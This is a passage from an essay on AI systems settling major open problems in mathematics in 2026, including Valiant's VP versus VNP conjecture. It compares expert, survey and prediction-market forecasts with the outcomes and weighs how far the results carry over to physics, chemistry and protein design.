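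The distinction between proofs and counterexamples is less sharp than it looks, though. Gasarch points out that even the unit-distance disproof needed infinitely many arrangements, which is close to a statement about all n. Many of the other counterexamples also involve a universal claim. Showing that an operator has no invariant subspace requires ruling out every subspace, and showing that a four-dimensional sphere is exotic requires ruling out every smooth way of matching it to the ordinary sphere. An algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis has to work on every input. Only a few of the results, such as the Jacobian counterexample, reduce to finding one object and doing a calculation.

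In one respect VP ≠ VNP was easier than some of these problems. Experts agreed almost unanimously that it was true, so it was clear which statement to prove. Expert opinion gave no such help with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which complexity theorists had used as a working assumption since 1999 and which turned out to be false. A model that only reproduced the opinions in its training data would have tried to prove the hypothesis. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% because of the refutation.

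### Recombining known methods

The objection that AI only recombines known methods is harder to dismiss because it accurately describes many of these results. Claude's August result on the Riemann zeta function combined recent work by several number theorists with a paper from 2000. The Navier–Stokes solution extended forcing. Alpöge calls the Riemann proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles the analogous problem for a different kind of number system. In its report on the October release, quoted by Slashdot, *Scientific American* said that mathematicians would need months to determine whether the proofs contained important new ideas or were "mostly mash-ups of existing techniques".

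Gasarch answers that perhaps 99% of all theorems use mathematics that people already know. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks recombination is easy. Every number theorist who read those papers could have tried the combination that gave Claude its August result, but none had. Anthropic says the decisive step was having "the courage to treat the entire space" at once, which earlier work had not done.

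If the objection is right and AI can only combine what is already in the literature, it should solve many problems quickly and then slow down as the useful combinations run out. The results so far don't look like that, because each batch has added to the methods available for the next. People used ideas from the unit-distance disproof to show that another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers, is false. OpenAI's result of 6 October was the starting point for Alpöge and Claude's proof six weeks later.

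Six months is too short to rule out a slowdown. The models could draw on more than a century of published mathematics in which many combinations of known ideas remained untried, and nobody knows how many are left. None of the results in the table clearly introduces the kind of new theory that occupies a field for decades, although it usually takes years to recognize such a theory.

### The failures nobody counts

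The table contains only successes. Companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom mention the ones they don't, so the table would look the same whether the models solved half of the problems they tried or one in a thousand.

*About FrontierMath*, by the AI-testing research group Epoch AI, calls the early results of 2026 an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Selection cannot weaken that conclusion, because one success is enough to support it. But we cannot infer from the successes alone how likely AI is to solve the next problem, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know.

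OpenAI's October release is the main exception. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. That is 9.3% of the number of problems, and Fortnow likewise puts the share solved at under 10%. The share of complete solutions is lower, since some of the 372, including the one on the Riemann hypothesis, only make substantial progress. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

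The failures also raise the thinking time per result. If failed attempts took three hours on average, like the successful ones, the whole project took 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or about 32 hours per result, which is still very little for a solution to an open problem.

The average doesn't show how the success rate varies with difficulty. Suppose 3,000 of the problems were minor questions that the model solved 12% of the time, and the other 1,000 were central ones that it solved 1% of the time. It would have solved 370 problems, almost exactly the reported number, but only ten central ones. A uniform rate of 9% would give nearly the same total. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and outsiders can't repeat the test because they don't have the model. A committee of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and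 OpenAI declined.

We also know how many problems were attempted in two smaller tests. In First Proof, outsiders chose ten problems that people had already solved, and OpenAI claimed to have solved six, though with hints. In September, OpenAI tried its model on all six Millennium Prize problems that were still open, and it solved one, Navier–Stokes. That is a high rate for problems of this standing, but the sample is very small and OpenAI spent heavily. According to thezvi, OpenAI's Noam Brown also said that the company had tried other major problems in August without success.

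Selection could explain the proofs of VP ≠ VNP only if the companies tried many famous problems and the models solved a few that happened to suit them, including Valiant's conjecture. At a 1% success rate per problem, a company that tried 100 central problems would have a 63% chance of solving at least one.

The scarcity of famous problems counts against this explanation. Complexity theory had perhaps two dozen open problems as well known as Valiant's conjecture. AI settled five of them between 6 October and 24 November: unique games, randomness in small memory, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, VP versus VNP and the exponent of matrix multiplication. Even if the companies tried all two dozen, the success rate was around 20%. That count is rough, but doubling it still gives a rate of about 10%. At a rate of 1%, the expected number of solutions would have been well under one.

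Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, makes a related argument in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He writes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis for decades as the result to watch for, whereas before November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Nobody outside complexity theory seems to have named Valiant's conjecture as a result to watch for, but specialists had singled it out since the late 1970s as the step before P versus NP, so they recognized its importance long before an AI solved it.

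OpenAI's model attempted P versus NP and three other Millennium problems in September, and all four are still open. Anthropic has published a more detailed record of failure, an appendix to its August work that lists dead ends by name. Several entries end in "no-go", and one describes "a side theorem, refereed, unused". If companies published such lists for every serious attempt, forecasters could estimate which kinds of problem are hard for AI. Epoch AI's fixed list of open problems serves a similar purpose because nobody can quietly drop the ones that models fail to solve.

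### A break in the trend or another point on it

VP ≠ VNP does not stand out on any single criterion. The Riemann hypothesis was more famous and was resolved a week earlier. AI had been producing general proofs since August at the latest, and most of the October results apparently needed only one prompt. Checking proofs in Lean had also become routine. The cost of the VP ≠ VNP proofs is unknown.

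The result on Valiant's conjecture is unusual because it combines three features: the conjecture was a central problem, its solution was a general proof with little room for numerical experiment, and two companies' models apparently found proofs without a mathematician guiding them. Among the results up to that date, only the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes close, and the companies have disclosed even less about how the models achieved it. Navier–Stokes was a famous problem, but OpenAI solved it by extending a recent human method at great expense. An expert guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the October results needed little help but were less important.

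That makes VP ≠ VNP another point on the trend, near the top. The trend is very steep. In February, OpenAI was giving its model hints on problems that people had already solved, and by late November AI had settled several of the central questions of a field. If there was a break, it came between August and early October, when AI went from isolated successes to hundreds of results that took a few hours each.

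The history of the permanent fits this reading. OpenAI's models improved the lower bound for formulas in August and the one for determinants by October, though both bounds were still limited to a fixed power of n. The company dates its full proof to 6 November. The proof looks like a sudden jump if compared only with the 47 years of human work, but it was the third and largest in a series of AI advances on the same polynomial within about three months.

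## What experts had predicted about AI and open problems

Three advances on the same polynomial in three months is fast, but it should change a forecast only if it was faster than expected. The argument's fifth premise is that experts expected the proof to come later, so we need to know what they had predicted.

We can score a forecast only if it has a deadline, a probability and an outcome that other people can recognize. The outcome is the hardest part to define, because "solving" a problem could mean announcing a proof, publishing it or winning a prize for it, and an AI system could solve the problem alone or "substantially assist" a person.

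Few forecasts, if any, were about Valiant's conjecture. Complexity theorists had often guessed when P versus NP would be resolved, but *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) notes that for other problems data on the odds "is scant". It cites Ryan Williams, who had published his probabilities that various conjectures in complexity theory are true, including 80% for P ≠ NP. Those probabilities don't show when he expected a proof.

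The nearest substitutes for forecasts about Valiant's conjecture are forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems and about theorems good enough for a leading mathematics journal. The conjecture was less famous than a Millennium problem and harder than most published theorems, so if people underestimated AI on both, they would probably have underestimated it on the conjecture too.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

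*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each researcher estimated when AI would be able to do each of four tasks from a list of 39, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

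Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do a task. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 22 years (2045) for proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and after 27 years (2050) for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem.

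AI did both in 2026. After the unit-distance result in May, a contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) wrote that they would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. So the survey's dates were about 19 and 24 years too late, or slightly more, because the tasks may have been feasible before AI did them.

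These figures are less exact than they look because the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. People who gave probabilities for fixed dates expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 34 years, while people who named the years expected it in 17. If the answers about Millennium problems split in the same ratio, the more optimistic half still expected to wait about 18 years.

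Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, which is odd because they didn't expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem until three years later. They may have considered Millennium problems beyond human ability in general. But they hadn't ruled out very fast progress, since they gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027.

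In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that, of 18 tasks also included in a 2016 survey, respondents to the later surveys predicted later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. AI researchers had become less optimistic about most of these tasks over seven years that included the release of ChatGPT.

### The forecasting panel of 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put a better question to its standing panel, LEAP. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The experts were computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and staff at policy think tanks. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, both groups estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem by each of three dates.

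The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them saying at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter saying 10% or less.

FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains the terms. AI "substantially assists" if five specialist mathematicians would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably not achievable without AI. A problem is "solved" when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. It does so only after the solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

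Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, noticed that because of the waiting period, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025 for the institute to accept it by the end of 2027. He put the chance of acceptance at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

Under these rules, the low forecasts for 2027 will turn out right even though AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, so the institute cannot accept it before autumn 2028. The institute took seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier, and a similar delay would push acceptance of the Navier–Stokes solution past 2030.

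The panel's forecasts therefore make the result less surprising than the survey of AI researchers does. The median expert gave 10% for 2027 and 20% for 2030, and linear interpolation between them gives about 13% for the end of 2028. That is the probability of a result this early if the expert had read the rules and accounted for the waiting period. If the expert overlooked the waiting period and considered only when a proof would appear, the probability was less than 10%.

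LEAP also collected the panel's reasons. Those with high forecasts pointed to gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and computers' ability to verify proofs. Many cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem and gave a timeline of a year to a year and a half. Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes.

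Most of those who gave low forecasts either didn't mention Hassabis or dismissed what companies say about themselves. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Others argued that Olympiad medals were a poor guide to whether AI could solve problems that can take a whole career. Several thought that current language models could not produce new concepts and that a solution would need a different kind of AI.

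### Prediction platforms

On Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, isinlor (2020) asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* and set no deadline. Some time after mid-November 2025, the combined forecast of 230 people was a 38% chance that it would. The site's median dates for related questions, shown on the same page, were September 2031 for the next Millennium problem to be solved by a human or AI, December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, and September 2072 for P versus NP. The Riemann date was 33 years too late, though only 21 people had contributed to it.

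The wording of a question can also make a forecast hard to score. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a peer-reviewed paper. Its 18 forecasters gave a median date of August 2035 and a 27% chance of an answer before 2030. The question is still open because no peer-reviewed paper has appeared yet. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* covers articles in the *Annals of Mathematics*, and its median forecast was May 2030. An article written by an AI model would not settle that question unless the journal listed the model as an author.

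On Manifold, where users bet play money, the 173 traders in *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* put the chance at 31%. Two smaller markets were both titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*. One, with 46 traders, gave a 55% chance for 2025–2029, while the other, with 53, gave 31% and had a central date of March 2034. With so few traders, one confident person can move the price a lot.

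The closest of these markets to Valiant's conjecture is Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, whose list came from Wikipedia in August 2025. Late that year, its 19 traders gave a 13% chance of a solution before 2027, 43% before 2030 and 56% before 2031, which implies even odds by around the middle of 2030. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came nearly four years earlier, in November 2026. The traders' estimates weren't very consistent, since the chance they gave for a solution before 2033 was slightly below the chance for one before 2032.

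Not every forecast was too cautious. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, asked about the period before July 2025. The 73 forecasters gave a median probability of 1%, and they were right by a little over a year.

### Gasarch's polls on P versus NP

Bill Gasarch polled complexity theorists about P versus NP three times, and the results show how specialists thought about a hard lower bound before AI had a serious chance of proving one. *The P=?NP Poll* (2002) had 100 respondents. The third poll, published in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* in 2019, had 124.

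The share expecting an answer before 2100 was 62% in 2002, 53% in 2012 and 66% in 2019. The last figure amazed Gasarch, who had seen little or no progress since 2012. In 2019, 55% of the people he knew to have thought seriously about the problem expected an answer by 2100, compared with 69% of the rest.

Many theorists had been too optimistic about how soon people would solve P versus NP. In 2002, 17 respondents predicted a solution before 2020. Juris Hartmanis, a founder of complexity theory, guessed 2012. Another respondent, Jeff Hirst, recalled telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that someone would solve the problem by 1990 "for sure". Béla Bollobás expected a proof that P equals NP within twenty years. He thought the problem might not be much harder than the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces, which Claude settled in December 2026.

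The polls also asked what methods would work. In 2002 one person answered "computer assisted", and Neil Immerman suspected that computer-generated lemmas would be very useful. In 2019 four respondents went further. Among them, Ryan Krusinga thought AI would bring an answer sooner than people expected, and Tom Schaefer was inclined to think a machine would find it on its own. Bogdan Grechuk predicted that within 20 years a mathematician's role would be to press a button and see whether a proof came out.

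Oliver Friedman's prediction was the most specific. He expected a neural network to settle P versus NP with a proof that people could verify step by step but that nobody would understand intuitively. P versus NP is still open, so he hasn't been proved right, but mathematicians described the papers refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis in much the same terms.

In 2019, Gasarch wrote on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow, that he doubted a computer would solve P versus NP but expected one to run his poll within ten years.

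### Predictions by individuals

The best-known prediction about machines and theorems was far too early. In a 1957 talk, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A program he had built with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had recently proved dozens of theorems from a logic textbook.

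A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. How wrong he was about mathematics depends on what counts as "important". In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra from the 1930s. If that counts, his prediction came true 29 years late. If the result must be one that most mathematicians care about, the first might be the unit-distance disproof of 2026, which came 59 years late.

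Christian Szegedy, then an AI researcher at Google, made a similar prediction in 2020. Computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so he thought they would do the same at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (November 2026) says that mathematicians took this for a joke, because he was extrapolating from two data points, but that it now looks conservative.

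Hassabis was closer still on timing, but wrong about which company would solve Navier–Stokes. A year and a half from January 2025 ended in July 2026, and OpenAI's model solved it two months later.

Specialists have sometimes predicted human progress correctly. According to Computational Complexity's *Problem X won't be solved in MY lifetime* (2022), Gasarch asked the number theorist Larry Washington in 1989 when someone would prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Washington said within ten years. Andrew Wiles had a complete proof by 1995.

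### Fortnow and Gasarch

Fortnow and Gasarch have written about the subject for years and have been unusually open about their mistakes. Fortnow wrote in a 2022 article that machine learning still failed at adding long lists of numbers. His "dream task" was to give an AI system one of his papers and have it fill in the details and verify the proof, and he thought this was a long way off.

*Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, January 2025) predicts that AI will verify well-written proofs in the "near future" and will "eventually" find critical steps for publishable theorems. These timeframes are too vague to test, but AI did gain the two abilities in the predicted order.

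In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity from 10 June 2026, Fortnow wrote that he did not expect a proof resolving P versus NP in his lifetime from "man or machine". He saw a "huge chasm" between the Erdős problem that AI had just solved and the Millennium problems. OpenAI's model solved a different Millennium problem 90 days later. Fortnow also advised against using Lean, because he couldn't get an AI to produce a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. Within six months, two companies had produced Lean proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

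The comments below that post come as close as anything to a forecast about Valiant's conjecture. One reader thought that complexity theory had too little mathematical structure, and too few known results, for automated proof search to work well. Another said they would be really impressed by any AI progress on a problem that the field's best people had failed to solve for more than a year, such as lower bounds for restricted Boolean circuits. A third disagreed with Fortnow and suggested that the shortest proof of P ≠ NP might combine ideas from three or four distant areas that no single person knows, and that AI could help with this. That is a fair description of Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, which combines Strassen's theory of matrix multiplication with diagonalization.

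On 4 November, less than three weeks before the proofs came out, Fortnow used Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) to revisit his 2022 article. He admitted he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs itself within five years. He still believed that P versus NP needed techniques AI would not invent, but had otherwise "given up predicting what AI will prove next".

Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity that in 2006 he expected a proof of the unique games conjecture by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI's model proved it that October. His 2016 forecast was right, though he had not been counting on a machine to find the proof.

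On 1 September 2026, Fortnow asked Gasarch why he hadn't blogged about OpenAI's ten results from August. Gasarch replied that he would wait until AI solved a Millennium problem. Fortnow said that this might not happen for a while, and Gasarch agreed. Seven days later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. According to OpenAI, its researchers had heard the rumour that prompted the attempt on the same day as that conversation.

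The mathematician who would have accepted the unit-distance paper for the *Annals* bet in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that AI mathematics was not about to reach a plateau. They also expected AI to soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as having been easy all along. They considered whether AI might be limited to proofs that take only a few hints to find, but saw no strong reason to expect that limit to last.

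### The errors in years

The table lists the date by which each forecaster saw an even chance, or the date they named. The dates for LEAP and Mayland were estimated by drawing a straight line between their figures for 2030 and 2040.

| Forecaster | Made in | Outcome | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | | | | | |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Theorem for a top journal | 2045 | May 2026 | 19 years too late |
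| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Millennium problem | 2050 | September 2026 | 24 years too late |
| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | Millennium problem, accepted by the Clay Institute | Mid-2038 | Autumn 2028 at the earliest | Up to 10 years too late |
| Gasarch | January 2026 | Unique games conjecture | 2036–2046 | October 2026 | 9–19 years too late |
| **Forecasters** | | | | | |
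| Mayland | 2025 | Millennium problem, accepted by the Clay Institute | Mid-2033 | Autumn 2028 at the earliest | Up to 5 years too late |
| Metaculus | After mid-November 2025 | Next Millennium problem | September 2031 | September 2026 | 5 years too late |
| Metaculus | After mid-November 2025 | Riemann hypothesis | December 2059 | November 2026 | 33 years too late |
| Manifold, 53 traders | Before September 2026 | Millennium problem | March 2034 | September 2026 | 7½ years too late |
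| Manifold, 19 traders | Late 2025 | One of 129 conjectures | Mid-2030 | November 2026 or earlier | Nearly 4 years too late |
| **Laboratory staff** | | | | | |
| Szegedy | 2020 | Better than people at proving theorems | 2030 | Arguably 2026 | Up to 4 years too late |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | Millennium problem | July 2026 | September 2026 | 2 months too early |

The laboratory staff predicted best and the experts worst. The professional and amateur forecasters came in between, apart from their date for the Riemann hypothesis. This ranking is shaky because the laboratory staff were only two people, Szegedy and Hassabis, whom we remember partly because they turned out to be right. Other laboratory staff have badly overstated what AI had done, as OpenAI's Kevin Weil did with GPT-5 and the Erdős problems.

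The AI researchers answered in 2023, two years before LEAP's panel, and had much less evidence, so it is fairer to compare each group's expected wait with the actual one. The AI researchers expected to wait 27 years for a Millennium problem and waited three, so they overestimated by a factor of nine. LEAP's experts expected to wait about 13 years and will wait at least three, a factor of four or less. Gasarch was off by a factor of at least 13, though he knew far more about his subject than almost anyone in either group.

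An even-odds date also leaves a 50% chance that the event will come earlier. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should see it happen one time in ten, so a single early result is weak evidence against a forecast. Several early results would normally be stronger evidence, but these share a cause. If the models improved much faster in 2026 than people expected, that one mistake explains nearly every row from 2023 onwards, which makes the table closer to one large surprise than to ten separate ones.

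### Why the forecasts were late

One reason is that people judged future models by the ones they had. In 2022, Fortnow cited the models' failure at arithmetic. In 2025, several of LEAP's forecasters pointed out that models solved fewer than 10% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Both facts were correct, but neither was strong evidence about what models would do two or three years later. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) argues that nobody understands well why the models perform as they do, so people have a poor sense of what comes next. Several mathematicians had told its author that they expected the laboratories to lose interest in mathematics soon. The author called this wishful thinking in October, and events the following month confirmed it.

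Extrapolating the trend would have worked better this time, as it did for Szegedy. But Simon also extrapolated from early success, and his forecast was off by decades. A forecaster in 2023 had no obvious way to tell whether extrapolation would work.

People also assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for machines. LEAP's low forecasters stressed that mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in 25 years, and Mayland estimated that the seven problems had been around for about a century on average. Those are good base rates for human mathematicians. Fortnow told Gasarch in 2019 that he would always put the solution to P versus NP 50 years away, because he thought of it as a random event with a constant rate. If the average wait is 50 years, the chance in any one year is about 2%, however long people have been trying. That reasoning works only if the same sort of people keep trying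 at the same pace, which is no longer the case when a company can put thousands of agents on a problem over a weekend.

AI researchers in the 2023 survey showed the same habit. They expected a robot to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, well before AI could prove a publishable theorem, but the theorem seems to have come first. Mayland knew about Moravec's paradox, the computer science term for the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. He said he had to keep his sense of the problems' difficulty from affecting his forecast too much, and his figure for 2030 was twice the panel's.

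Vague questions harmed the forecasts less than these two mistakes did, and they sometimes hid an error instead of causing it. Many forecasts for 2027 will look accurate because of the Clay Institute's waiting period, which has nothing to do with AI. Mayland suspected that the waiting period had also lowered the panel's figures for 2030. Hassabis's statement was the biggest influence on his own forecast, and he had expected the other panellists to give it more weight. Those who ignored it were following a sensible policy about company announcements, but the policy failed in this case.

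Whether the proofs of VP ≠ VNP came sooner than expected depends on when the forecast was made. They came far sooner than AI researchers expected in 2023, and sooner than most forecasters and complexity theorists expected at the start of 2026. By 22 November, the unique games conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis had all been resolved within seven weeks, so the proofs were much less surprising to anyone who had followed those results.

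## What the proofs show about automating other sciences

People surprised by the proofs of VP ≠ VNP should now expect more from AI in mathematics. Whether they should also expect more from it in biology, chemistry and physics depends on the argument's sixth premise, that AI's ability in mathematics carries over to other fields.

One reason to expect similar results in other fields is that the models are general-purpose. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna and colleagues credited OpenAI's 6.2 Astra with the main ideas of their spanning-tree algorithm. A day later, OpenAI published laboratory tests of proteins designed with a model of the same generation. Proof is also a demanding test of reasoning, because one wrong step can invalidate a 70-page argument. Scientists also need long chains of correct reasoning, for instance to derive a prediction from a theory or work out which explanations an experiment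 rules out. So a model that can prove VP ≠ VNP should be able to do a good part of the work scientists do at their desks.

Pure mathematics, however, has four features that most research lacks:

1. A computer can check a proposed proof cheaply and reliably.
2. Nobody has to run a physical experiment.
3. Most of what one needs to know to prove a theorem is in print.
4. The famous problems come already stated.

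If AI's success depends on these features, its results should get worse where they are missing. Some of them are missing even within mathematics.

### The parts of mathematics that Lean cannot check

Mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking, build theories that make many related questions easier, and explain results so that others can use them. Lean cannot check whether anyone has done these things well.

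Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people can't collect answers and leave the understanding to someone else, because without understanding they don't know what to ask. For example, an engineer who knows only that the new theorem rules out small circuits for computing the permanent exactly might give up, without thinking to ask whether an estimate would be good enough. If it would, and the matrix has no negative entries, the engineer can use a fast random-sampling method that Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published in 2004.

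We have the most evidence about explanation, and it is mixed. Bill Gasarch complained in Computational Complexity that most or all of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read, "even by experts". Lance Fortnow had Claude rewrite the proof of the unique games conjecture, and Gasarch wondered why OpenAI hadn't asked Claude for better versions of its papers. Some of the bad writing was evidently avoidable. OpenAI has since promised $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians understand and build on AI results, so it seems to expect that people will have to do a lot of the explaining.

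Lech Mazur's AI-assisted proof of Sendov's conjecture is dated 5 August. The conjecture is that every zero of certain polynomials has a critical point within distance 1. A week later, Terence Tao published a reworked version of the proof in *A digestion of the proof of Sendov's conjecture* (2026). The paper also proves a stronger conjecture by Phelps and Rodriguez, that the distance is strictly less than 1 except for one family of polynomials. That family includes x² − 1, whose only critical point is exactly 1 away from each zero. *Sendov's conjecture in Lean* contains a formal version of Tao's argument that proves both conjectures.

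Tao was unusually well placed to do this because he had proved the conjecture himself for polynomials of large enough degree. Even at his pace of a week per result, one person would need seven years to digest the 372 results in OpenAI's October release. Gasarch doubts that everyone will bother. He compares the danger to students having ChatGPT do their homework and not reading it closely enough to learn anything. By early November, though, Quanta Magazine was reporting a race to simplify AI proofs.

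Explanation may still be the easiest of these jobs to automate, since Claude already does some of it on request. Mathematicians could help by rewarding it more. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, calls proofs a proxy for the real goal, human understanding, and the proxy fails once a machine can produce a proof nobody understands. He wants universities to give academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as they do for solving an open problem.

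There is less evidence about whether AI can come up with theories and questions. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics as many people say it solved chess and Go. The comparison is imperfect, because the rules of chess fix what counts as winning, while mathematicians must decide which definitions and problems are worth having. Gasarch imagines that within ten years AI will have proved everything that known techniques can prove. Progress would then depend on new ideas, which he thinks current language models probably can't supply, although they might help design a system that can. The 2026 results don't settle this, because people supplied nearly all the questions whose origin we know.

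### Physics and chemistry at a desk

The closest thing to a clean test outside mathematics comes from theoretical physics. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026), a former physicist, describes a challenge he had issued to AI companies. He had read confident experts on both sides of the argument about AI, and he wanted to see a model do something he knew from experience to be hard.

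He asked for a nine-loop amplitude in N=4 super-Yang–Mills. Physicists use an amplitude to calculate how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. They compute it as a series of corrections, called loops, each much harder than the one before. N=4 super-Yang–Mills is a theory with so much symmetry that it is easier to calculate with than the theories of real particles. He chose a long computation over a problem that needed a new idea because nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. Claude completed the calculation about a month after he issued the challenge.

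This does show transfer beyond mathematics, but not very far beyond it. Claude kept most of the advantages it had in mathematics because the problem was already stated, nobody had to build experimental equipment, and physicists can test a proposed amplitude against conditions that any correct one has to meet.

Chemists depend more on instruments. In June, *Making Claude a chemist* (Kamber, 2026) still called AI's role in chemistry "largely aspirational". Kamber, a chemist at Anthropic, was testing Claude on NMR spectra, which record how the atoms in a sample respond to a magnetic field. Chemists use these spectra to work out a molecule's structure. By August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported a test in which Claude Opus 5, a publicly available model, used such data to assess a compound's identity and purity. The Next Web's *Anthropic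 says Claude designed working protein binders* says the job took minutes. That saves a chemist time on analysis, but somebody still has to make the compound and record its spectrum.

Models also still fail at many scientific tasks that can be done on a computer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem at around the same time. But the previous version of Anthropic's model, Fable 5, had scored only 24.7%, so the gap between these results may not last.

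### Protein binders

The best laboratory evidence comes from the design of binders, proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target such as a toxin or a receptor on a cell. Many medicines work by attaching to something in the body, so designing a binder is often the first step towards a drug. Anthropic says this has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. The usual measure of success is the hit rate, the share of tested designs that bind. Anthropic says 10–15% is typical.

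Anthropic and OpenAI published four sets of protein-design results between August and November, and outside laboratories made and measured the proteins each time. Wilke's *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (2026) quotes the totals for August. Results from Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 followed by mid-September. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes an October project, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* appeared on 24 November.

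| Test | Targets | Targets with a binder | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | 15 | 14 | 1,320 | 354 (27%) |
| Anthropic, by mid-September | 12 | 12 | Unknown | Nearly 50% |
| Anthropic, October (scorpion toxins) | 5 | 4 | 211 | 17 (8%) |
| OpenAI, November | 5 | 5 | 322 | 35 (11%) |

The targets differed, and the standard for counting a design as bound probably did too, so the rates don't show that the models got worse in the autumn. Targets vary greatly in difficulty. The Next Web reports that none of the 90 designs Claude made for maltose-binding protein in August worked. If each had had a 5% chance of binding, there would have been a 99% chance that at least one would bind. OpenAI's results also varied by target. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 binders were for IL-17A and only one was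 for TrkA.

OpenAI's rate of 11% is unimpressive by the field's standards. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares it with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist program for protein design. GPT-6 models did much better at altering proteins that already worked. When they redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions bound their target. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five antibodies used as treatments, 179 still bound theirs.

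### How much of the success was the model's

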